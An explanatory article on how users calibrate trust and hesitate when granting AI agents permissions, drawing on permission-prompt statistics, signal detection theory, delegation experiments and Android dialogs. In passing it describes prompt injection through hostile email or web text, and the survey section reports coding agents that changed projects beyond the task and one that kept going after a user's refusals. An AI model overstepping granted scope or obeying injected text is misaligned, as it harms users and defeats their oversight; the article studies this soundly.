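# Trust and hesitation when granting AI agents powerful access

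## What does well-calibrated trust in an AI agent mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. Many products leave part of the decision about which tools the agent may use, and on what, to the user. They do this through a permission prompt, a dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse one action or one kind of access. A permission's scope is the range of data and actions it covers, which can be anything from a single file to everything on a computer.

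Researchers usually describe the goal of decisions about an agent's access as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is at the task. Overtrust is trust above what the agent's reliability warrants, and it leads users to let harmful actions through. Undertrust is trust below that level, and it leads users to do by hand, or leave undone, work that the agent would have done well. The idea comes from research on earlier automation in cockpits and factories, and it needs some adaptation to apply to a dialog box with two buttons.

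Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, by default on most subscription plans, an automated check instead reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

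### One request for a mailbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to list last month's travel receipts for an expense claim, and the assistant requests full access to the user's mailbox. Full access would let it read every message, send mail in the user's name and delete anything. The task requires much less, perhaps reading a dozen messages from one month.

The user first has to notice the request, which they may miss if the dialog looks just like the last twenty. Then they have to understand it, including consequences that the wording leaves out. A mailbox receives password-reset links for other accounts, so access to email can lead to access to a bank account. Strangers can also send messages to that mailbox. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) quotes a warning from Anthropic that attackers hide instructions in websites, emails or documents to trick an AI into harmful actions.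 Because of this technique, known as prompt injection, a well-behaved assistant can still do damage once it starts reading incoming mail.

Next the user judges whether the receipts are worth the exposure, and answers. Finally, the system enforces the answer, but the result can still differ from what the user intended. If the permission never expires, the assistant can still send mail next spring, long after the expense claim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends that tools separate what an agent technically may do from what the user meant it to do. It also notes that a user who denies one action may or may not want to rule out the whole approach. "Refuse" on the mailbox prompt could mean "never touch my mail" or just "find a narrower way".

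Any of these steps can go wrong, usually without changing the record. In a log file, an approval from someone who never read the dialog looks the same as one from someone who considered it for a minute.

Hesitation is the user's reluctance to grant access, while the pause is the time between the request and the answer, whether the user chooses it or the software imposes it, for instance by greying out the "Allow" button for five seconds. A reluctant user may refuse in half a second, and a willing one may take two minutes because the phone rang. Researchers sometimes infer hesitation from the pause. For example, *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) cites a list of nine behaviours that serve as measures of trust, including decision time and response time. That seems reasonable in a laboratory, where little else competes for a participant's attention. At someone's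 desk, a pause is weak evidence of reluctance, and a pause that the software imposes is no evidence at all.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In this account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, such as reliance, only as far as circumstances permit.

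How much people rely on an AI agent can differ considerably from how much they trust it. A user who doubts the assistant may click "Allow" at ten to six because an expense claim is due at six. Another user who has no doubts may refuse because an employer's policy forbids it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on an AI system, and it treats overreliance strictly as behavior, whatever the person feels. A click on "Allow" is therefore evidence of reliance, but much weaker evidence of trust.

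Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Lee and See sort the information that bears on it into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, which for the mailbox assistant covers its record at finding receipts. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation, which would include whether the assistant treats text inside an email as information or as an instruction to follow. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent, which includes whether the company behind the assistant built it for this kind of job. According to the research they reviewed, trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A new user of an agent often has only performance to go on, in the form of a few tasks that went well, and those tasks may not have included a hostile email.

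Goroza and colleagues designed a game that puts separate numbers on trust, reliance and capability. The player and a robot called Otto sort puzzle pieces from a conveyor belt. Otto can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, depending on the round. The player decides from moment to moment what share of the work to hand over, and every 20 pieces the belt stops and the player reports how much they trust Otto. The publication describes the design but reports no results yet. Suppose Otto can handle half the pieces. A player who trusts it as if it could handle 80%, but hands over only half, overtrusts Otto and still relies on it to the right degree. Unlike the player, a user facing the mailbox prompt must grant all of the access on offer or none of it.

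### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe good trust by three properties. One is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, perfect calibration is the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the line and distrust (their word for undertrust) below it. They connect overtrust with what Parasuraman and Riley had called misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, and distrust with disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped.

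Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. For example, one assistant might pick the right receipts 95 times in 100 and another 60 times. A user trusts the first as if it were right 80 times and the second as if it were right 75 times. The user's average trust across the two is exactly correct, at 77.5, but it is nearly useless for deciding which assistant should get access to the mailbox.

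Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a user might trust the assistant to find receipts but not to send replies. With high temporal specificity, the user's trust would change when the assistant's capability changes, such as after a software update or when it moves from mail the user wrote to mail from strangers. A request for full access bundles reading, sending and deleting into one question, so a user who trusts the assistant only to read mail must either allow all three or refuse all three.

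*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust appropriate when a person's belief about how trustworthy a system is matches its actual trustworthiness, and reserves "calibrated" for trust that became appropriate through correction over repeated interactions. A first-time user can have appropriate trust by luck, but nothing keeps that trust appropriate when the agent changes.

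Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibration as the target because it presupposes a known right answer and a fixed set of options. They call decisions that meet these conditions small-world problems, and argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibration to large-world problems, where people only partly know their own goals or the possible outcomes. In their account, delegating to an AI is one of several ways to handle uncertainty, along with adopting rules or proceeding in small steps. The mailbox example partly supports their view, since the user could forward the twelve receipts to the assistant or export a single month of mail, and neither option appears in the dialog.

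On the other hand, it is often clear whether an agent should take a particular action in a mailbox. A user who asks for an expense claim clearly doesn't want the assistant to delete ten years of mail. It makes sense to score a user's decisions about single actions like this as right or wrong. The objection applies more strongly to open-ended grants of access, where the harm may come from a use that neither the user nor the designer had thought of.

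### Why the approval rate says little

The easiest figure to collect about permission prompts is the approval rate, the share that users accept. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts and suggests that many are clicking through by reflex. They may well be, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it.

Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 2 and approves the other 998, for an approval rate of 99.8%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%, only 0.2 percentage points higher. A rate of 97% would, if anything, be suspiciously low, because it means the reviewer refused 30 requests per 1,000, at least 28 of them harmless. The rate would be 97% whether those 30 included both harmful requests or neither.

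Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently can push back. The comparison is suggestive, but a plan is a proposal for how to do the work, and users may want it changed for many reasons unrelated to danger.

Two other rates do the job better. The catch rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. The false-refusal rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. If p is the fraction of requests that are harmful, then:

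approval rate = 1 − p × H − (1 − p) × F

When p is tiny, the term containing H is close to zero, so the approval rate is very nearly 1 − F. It then depends mostly on how often people refuse harmless things and very little on whether they catch harmful ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

H and F still mix two different qualities of a reviewer. Psychologists separate them with a standard method called signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception, such as how well people hear a faint tone against noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and lists later uses in medical diagnosis, lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection.

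Applied to permission prompts, the theory works like this. Every request strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap: some harmful requests look innocent, and some harmless ones look alarming. The reviewer has a threshold, usually an unspoken one, and refuses whatever looks more suspicious than that. Two numbers describe the situation:

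d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d', is how far apart harmful and harmless requests look to the reviewer, in standard deviations. If d' is 0, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the reviewer's threshold between approving and refusing. If c is 0, the reviewer leans neither way. A negative c means the reviewer leans toward refusing, and a positive c means the reviewer leans toward approving.

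The sign of c depends on which response counts as "yes". *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts rejection as "yes", which gives the signs used here. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting the AI's advice as "yes", so a negative c in that paper describes someone who tends to accept. Anyone comparing values of c across studies needs to check which convention each one uses.

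The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who receive the same requests, 2 in 1,000 of which are harmful. The rates in the first row come from a worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov, and the rest follow from the formulas.

| Reviewer | Catch rate H | False-refusal rate F | d' | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 69.0% |
| Fairly lenient | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2.0 | +0.5 | 93.2% |
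| Very lenient | 30.9% | 0.6% | 2.0 | +1.5 | 99.3% |
| Refuses 1% at random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 | +2.3 | 99.0% |

The first three reviewers tell harmful requests from harmless ones equally well and differ only in how suspicious they must be before they refuse. The fourth can't tell the two apart at all. Judged by approval rates, the fourth looks slightly more careful than the third, even though the third catches about thirty times as many harmful requests.

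The remedy for a low catch rate depends on its cause. If the cause is poor sensitivity, the user needs a clearer dialog or better information. If it is a lenient criterion, the user could have spotted the problem and needs a reason to be stricter. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and that finding has led to remedies that would not work if the inspectors were losing sensitivity.

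A higher refusal rate doesn't make a better reviewer either. Chen and colleagues had five language models review another AI's recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how the AI had checked its own work, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The reviewers caught nearly every error regardless of the level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. These figures don't apply to people reading prompts, because the reviewers were AIs and could always see the evidence of each error. They do show that a test that counts only caught errors can miss when a reviewer has started rejecting almost everything.

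The measures assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and harmless requests, which may not hold. They also break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers commonly move such rates inward by a fraction of one trial. A worse problem is that harmful requests are rare. Someone who meets 2 in 1,000 requests can only have a catch rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, none of which is a decent estimate. This is why experimenters plant dangerous requests and pool the answers of many people. Even a well-measured catch rate doesn't distinguish a user who never saw the dialog from one who read it and misjudged it, because both count as misses.

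### When checking pays

Reading a prompt takes time, and most prompts are harmless, so it is fair to ask whether reading is worth it. Compare a user who reads each prompt with one who approves everything unread. Let L be the loss from one harmful action. Reading prevents, on average, a loss of p × H × L per prompt, so checking pays when:

p × H × L > cost of the time

Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $5,000, and a reviewer whose time is worth $100 an hour spends ten seconds reading each request, at a cost of about $0.28. A reviewer who catches 14% of harmful requests saves an average of $0.70 per request, which is more than the review costs. At a 5% catch rate, the saving falls to $0.25, slightly less than the cost. Review breaks even at a catch rate of about 5.6%. The loss and the share of harmful requests are invented, but the 14% and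 5% catch rates are close to what Anthropic measured among paid testers overall and after 50 or more prompts, respectively.

False refusals add (1 − p) × F × K to the expected cost of checking each prompt, where F is the false-refusal rate and K is the cost of rework when the user refuses a harmless request. If F is 3% and rework takes three minutes at the same wage (K = $5), this adds $0.15 per prompt and raises the break-even point to about 8.6%.

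The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the worst outcome costs $50, the expected loss is five cents a prompt, so even a perfect reviewer would save less than the 28 cents of reading time. If it costs $50,000, a catch rate of 0.6% is enough to cover the reading time, leaving false refusals aside. A ten-second review is probably wasted on a request to read one calendar entry but probably worthwhile for full access to a mailbox. A user whose trust has good resolution and specificity, in Lee and See's sense, would spend more time on requests that could lead to larger losses.

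People who skip the reading may therefore be making a sensible choice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users reject advice about passwords and security warnings because the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks would do them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to code that agents write, and cites research in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. But users may count only their own losses, and the mailbox also contains other people's messages, and perhaps an employer's.

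Reading the permission dialog also has to be able to change the user's answer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that can verify a stored fact before acting on it. If no possible result of the check would change the decision, any money spent on checking is wasted. Similarly, a user who will click "Allow" whatever the dialog contains has a catch rate of zero, however long the dialog stays on the screen.

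The same quantities determine how strict a reviewer should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing people's skill with AI, gives the standard formula for the best threshold and presents it as a formal version of Lee and See's calibrated trust, with over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Counting only the losses already described, the reviewer should refuse once a request looks β times as typical of harmful requests as of harmless ones, where:

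β = [(1 − p) / p] × (K / L)

With the numbers above, β is almost exactly 1, which corresponds to a neutral criterion, c = 0. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 would catch 84% of harmful requests, refuse 16% of harmless ones, and have an approval rate of only 84%. If a false refusal costs $50 instead of $5, the best criterion for that reviewer shifts to about +1.15, and the approval rate rises to roughly 98%. So no particular approval rate can identify a careful user, even in principle, until someone has assigned a dollar cost to both kinds of mistake.

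In the original example, the reviewer with a 14% catch rate prevents $0.70 of the $5 expected loss per prompt, leaving $4.30. A smaller scope, such as permission to read only one month of mail, lowers L for every prompt, including those nobody reads.

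## Why do people hesitate before granting broad access?

Many users already prefer narrow access to broad access, for several reasons. The most detailed evidence comes from *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 people to see whether a larger group recognised the habits described in the interviews. Of the respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and the other eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

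| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant | Tool or vendor the user trusts | 57.0% |
| More likely to grant | Safeguards that limit risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
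| Less likely to grant | Request that doesn't match the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Root access (unrestricted control of the computer) | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

### What the user doubts

The simplest doubt is whether the agent is competent. Experience seems to resolve this doubt. Two interviewees became more willing to grant permissions as they got to know particular agents or models, and 31.8% of survey respondents watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. In Lee and See's terms, this trust is based on performance alone.

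A competent agent may still do something the user didn't ask for. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README. Both agents overreached, meaning they did more than the task called for, but neither broke a permission. A third interviewee, debugging with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, so it may not have bypassed anything, but the worry was that the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had.

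Some people also worry about where the data goes, even before they see a permission prompt. One interviewee first decides whether a project's data may go to an AI tool, and doesn't use the tool if the data is sensitive. Another wants to know where the code ends up and whether anyone will train a model on it. A third is more comfortable when the model runs on the employer's infrastructure. Even an agent that made no mistakes would not reassure these users, because they doubt the company that receives the data.

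Users also consider whether they could undo the result. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer, even though it was running in a confined environment. When an agent proposes a deletion, this person asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. Backups and Git, which stores earlier versions of files, make most mistaken deletions recoverable, but a leak of sensitive data, such as a medical record, cannot be undone. That may be why only 23.4% of respondents rule out deletion entirely, while 61.7% rule out access to sensitive data.

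Finally, people hesitate over how far the access reaches. Besides root access, interviewees refused to grant access to production systems, cloud environments and anything outside the folder they were working in. One wouldn't let an agent change any settings on the machine. These limits guard against failures the user hasn't thought of, since confining an agent to one folder limits the damage it can do, whatever the cause.

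A single request can raise several of these doubts, and people's answers depend on the setting. For example, 30.8% of respondents are more careful at work than on personal projects. Wu and colleagues also found that which data people let an agent use depends on context.

### What people report and what they do

All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked them against logs or watched respondents answer a prompt. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

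When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some look at one part of the request, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Most say they take more care when the stakes are higher, with 76.6% checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely and 63.6% doing so for unexpected requests. Some (22.4%) refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time. In an experiment by Yan, people who could set standing rules, which decide a whole class of actions in advance, also chose "ask" for most of those rules.

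The answers are not entirely consistent. In a later question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but 47.7% had said they read the requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore claimed the first but not the second. Perhaps they count a glance at the file name as close attention.

Survey respondents showed a similar gap between understanding and belief. Of the 115, 73.0% said they fully understand what their agents do, yet 62.6% sometimes doubt that agents are doing what they claim. At least 41 people, more than a third of the sample, therefore gave both answers. One interviewee's remark suggests how someone could hold both views: "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." A developer can read every changed line and still not know which files the agent opened while working. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described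 their understanding as partial or absent, compared with about a quarter of survey respondents, who only selected from options.

Another interviewee distinguished more sharply between trust and belief: "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." People with such doubts may still grant access.

### Delegation outside software

Developers are an unusual group, and most of them can read a command. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Participants rated how much of nine hypothetical tasks, each from a different area of life, an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel had the highest average rating, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Across all tasks, 15.0% of ratings were for the AI to do everything and 16.0% were for it to do nothing.

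Trust was the best predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each additional point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting about 0.47 points more automation, after adjustment for the other factors. People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less automation, about 0.08 points for each point of worry. This worry is a reason to hesitate even if the agent works perfectly, because someone who enjoys planning a holiday, for example, loses that enjoyment by delegating it.

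Concern about privacy had no independent association with how much people wanted to delegate in a model that held trust constant. If privacy concerns make people trust an agent less, the model would attribute some of their effect to trust. The result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the practitioners who would never share sensitive data.

The two surveys also differ in that Wheeler's respondents considered handing over tasks, while the practitioners considered granting access. Wheeler's respondents wanted the AI to do the whole task in 25.3% of their ratings for communication, the highest share in any area. Most of the practitioners would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Differences between the samples may explain much of the contrast, but a person can easily want to hand over a task and still hesitate to grant the access it requires.

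When respondents described how they wanted the AI to work, some asked for what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a person makes the important decisions. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The question didn't mention oversight, and only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a veto. The share of people who want such control may well be higher, but these answers don't show that most people ask for it unprompted.

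### Wanting to be the one who decides

Some people may keep a decision for themselves simply because they like having control over it. This is hard to show, because people may also refuse to delegate because they are overconfident, dislike risk, or expect the other party to choose badly.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these explanations with a two-part experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In the first part, participants could keep a decision or hand it to another person, and the researchers found the point at which each participant considered the two options equally attractive. At that point, each option amounted to a gamble with known payoffs and odds. In the second part, the same people put a price on the two gambles with no decision attached.

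Suppose a participant values the gamble from delegating at $12 and the gamble from keeping control at $10, but was indifferent between delegating and keeping control in the first part. The right to decide must have been worth $2 to them. A dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because the same person priced both gambles. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake.

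Buffat and colleagues confirmed the results for individuals in a 2023 replication. This is the only attempt listed under *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* in the public record of replications kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research.

The participants in that experiment were delegating to people. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of AI were the main obstacle, they should have been more willing to delegate to the human. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people and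 found that they were also more willing to delegate moral decisions to an AI than to a human, although earlier research had suggested that people prefer human judgement for such decisions.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes closer to the choice that users of AI agents face. People negotiating with several parties could use an AI as an advisor, which suggests moves, or as a delegate, which makes them. They preferred the advisor even though the delegate brought economic gains, and those who chose the advisor talked about staying in control. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people place a high value on control, but only after seeing the results, and they call the findings suggestive. One participant who turned down the AI altogether said "I don't trust AI bots", so distrust also played some part.

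A refusal can therefore come from undertrust or from a preference for control, and it looks the same either way. Better evidence that the agent is reliable should help with undertrust, but it would do little to sway users who prefer control, since they may already believe the agent is good at the job.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

A user's trust can also fall too far after the agent makes a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. They first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, made 15 of their own, did both, or did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

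In the first study, with 361 participants, relying on the model would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for a participant's own forecasts. But people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

Confidence ratings from the first study suggest why. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. The participants made larger errors than the model, yet their confidence in their own forecasts differed less between groups. It averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference small enough to be chance.

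A desire for control might explain part of this, since most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human. But it can't explain all of it, because seeing the model perform still put people off in the fourth study, where the alternative was another participant's forecasts and nobody kept control either way. Participants in that study were, however, more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than earlier participants had been to bet on it against themselves.

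One of the five studies, which had 410 online participants predict how US states rank by number of airline passengers, gave weaker evidence than the rest. Among participants who had seen the model win, the effect could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the study with 1,036 participants and found the effect again (p = 0.002).

Later work has cast doubt on how general algorithm aversion is. A conference abstract, *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, points out that studies in which people receive advice and then make their own estimate rarely find this aversion. Most find no difference or a preference for advice that supposedly comes from an algorithm. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people chose between algorithms and human decision-makers in financial and romantic matters. It found limited evidence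 that people avoid algorithms by default.

These experiments differ in design from the original ones, so they aren't failed replications. Someone who takes advice keeps the final decision, while the participants betting on the business students had to hand over all ten forecasts or none. In the 2015 experiments, too, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose to rely on it. The aversion appeared after people saw it make errors. If people respond to AI agents the same way, first-time users would grant access willingly, then restrict it too much after seeing one mistake, though none of these experiments involved an agent with access to anyone's files.

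### Is the hesitation well aimed?

Much of the practitioners' caution makes sense in terms of expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The loss is smaller when actions can be reversed or access is narrow, and harm is more likely when a request doesn't match the task.

Enthusiasm for read-only access is harder to defend in general. An agent that can only read a folder can't delete it, but it can still expose a secret if it also has some way to send information out, such as web access. Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection. For the mailbox assistant, the common rule of thumb that reading is safe conflicts with another, that email is off limits. The second is the better rule for a whole mailbox, but it is probably too strict for a folder of twelve receipts.

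Hesitating at a prompt is also too late to prevent some kinds of overreach. The interviewee whose agent changed the wrong projects had already given it access to the entire workspace. Granting narrower access at the start would have helped, but paying closer attention to later prompts might not have.

The argument that people delegate too little starts with the benefits they give up. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, which linked the adoption of coding agents to a sustained rise in the number of code changes that developers got merged. Merged changes are an imperfect measure of useful work, but a user who refuses all of an agent's requests gets none of the benefit. For nearly half of the 844 work tasks in an audit by Shao and colleagues, which Wheeler and colleagues cite, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically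 necessary. However, the experts were judging what the technology requires, and the workers may have had other reasons for wanting people involved.

A rough calculation shows when refusing is a mistake. Let B be the value of the time that delegation saves, and let V be what keeping the decision is worth to the user. Ignoring the cost of reading the prompt, the user should grant access when:

B > p × L + V

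With the earlier figures, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5,000 loss and time worth $100 an hour, an agent that saves ten minutes gives a B of about $16.67 against an expected loss of $5. A user who has no particular attachment to the decision gives up nearly $12 by refusing. Refusing becomes the better choice if harm is more likely than about 1 in 300. If the user narrows the scope so that the worst outcome costs $50, granting access is the better choice unless harm is more likely than about 1 in 3.

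Someone who values keeping the decision at $15 would be right to refuse in the first case, even with perfectly calibrated trust. In the experiments on control, people likewise gave up money for something they wanted, so the results don't by themselves show that people are making errors. The results on algorithm aversion look more like an error, because the participants lost confidence in the model faster than its record justified.

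The laboratory evidence is also limited because, in the forecasting experiments, a wrong choice cost a few dollars at most and no attacker was trying to mislead the model. Relying on a model that is more accurate on average makes sense when every error does about the same harm, but an agent that is more accurate than its user can still be the worse choice if its rare failures do far more harm. But people who delete files by hand also sometimes delete the wrong one, so a fair estimate of p should count only the risk that the agent adds.

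Caution about root access and sensitive data seems well founded, since the possible losses are large and hard to reverse. The argument that people delegate too little is much stronger for bounded, reversible work, such as editing files under version control. Practitioners also say they are most willing to hand over this kind of work, so the survey gives little reason to think that developers hesitate mainly over the wrong tasks, though it can't show how often they refuse a harmless request.

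### How a little control changes the choice

Giving people a small say in the result makes them more willing to rely on an algorithm. In a follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people predict 20 high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Everyone learned that a statistical model was available and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth saw the forecasts and could use them as much as they liked.

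People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and their predictions were better as a result. Human adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, but here using the model at all helped more than the adjustments hurt. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to need only a little control. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

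For permissions, this suggests letting users grant part of a request, for instance by choosing which mail folder the assistant may read. That would give users some of the control they want and reduce the possible loss. But if people care so little about how much control they have, a bare "Allow" button might reassure them almost as well without limiting the agent's access.

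## What do people learn about risk from a permission dialog?

A permission dialog is often the only description of the risk that a user sees before granting access. It can inform the decision only if the user notices it, understands the words, connects the permission to something that could happen, and sees it while refusing is still practical.

These conditions resemble Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model, a standard model of how people process warnings. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) applied it to smartphones. The model's steps are attention, comprehension, beliefs, motivation and behaviour, in that order, and a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant.

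If 70% of users met the first condition, 70% of those met the second, and so on through all four, only 24% would make an informed decision. The rest might still refuse a harmful request by luck or because they refuse most requests, but not because of anything they learned from the dialog.

### Android's installation screen

In 2011, anyone installing an Android app saw a list of its permissions on the final installation page and could accept them all or cancel. Each permission had a large category heading, a smaller label, and details that appeared only if the user tapped it. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online, then observed and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop.

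In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also had the 25 participants install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions, and then asked what had been on the previous page. They excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four (17%) had looked at the permissions, ten knew that the page listed them but hadn't looked, and ten didn't know they were there. The two results are close, but the second is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 37%. Three of those who hadn't looked said they used to, which may be an early sign of habituation, the weakening of a response to something people see repeatedly.

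Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows an app to do. Of the 302 people who answered all three, eight (about 3%) got them all right. An answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no incorrect ones. By this strict standard, 21% of answers were correct, but 53% included at least one correct option. Many people roughly understood what a permission was about but were wrong about how much it allowed.

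The category headings seem to have caused some of these errors. The permission to dial phone numbers appeared under "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly answered that it let an app place calls, but 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Headings this broad make almost every app look dangerous, which gives users little reason to read the individual permissions.

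People also had trouble working out what an app's permissions did not allow. The researchers asked the coffee-shop participants whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 people whose app lacked this permission, 11 thought it could send texts anyway, and some inferred this from its access to the internet or to phone calls. One of the 11 had some Android programming experience but didn't know whether texting needed a separate permission.

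Android had 134 permissions at the time, and users could only tell which ones an app had not requested if they knew which ones existed. Someone who grants an assistant permission to "read your email" has the same problem. Unless they already know that sending is a separate permission, they can't tell from the wording that the assistant won't be able to send email.

The screen did help some people. Five of the 25 participants could describe an app they had decided not to install because of its permissions, but two of those five did very poorly when asked to explain what permissions meant. Only two participants had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

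### Asking at the moment of use

An installation screen also appears before the user has tried the app, so they can't tell which feature needs which permission. Android's designers had chosen it because they feared that people who saw too many prompts would start accepting all of them. The iPhone instead showed a prompt the first time an app tried to access something like the user's location, and Android switched to a similar system with version 6.0.

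Before that switch, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) studied how much the circumstances of a request matter. It started from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that using personal information in ways people don't expect violates their privacy. For example, a person may expect a map app to check their location while the map is open, but not while the phone is in a pocket.

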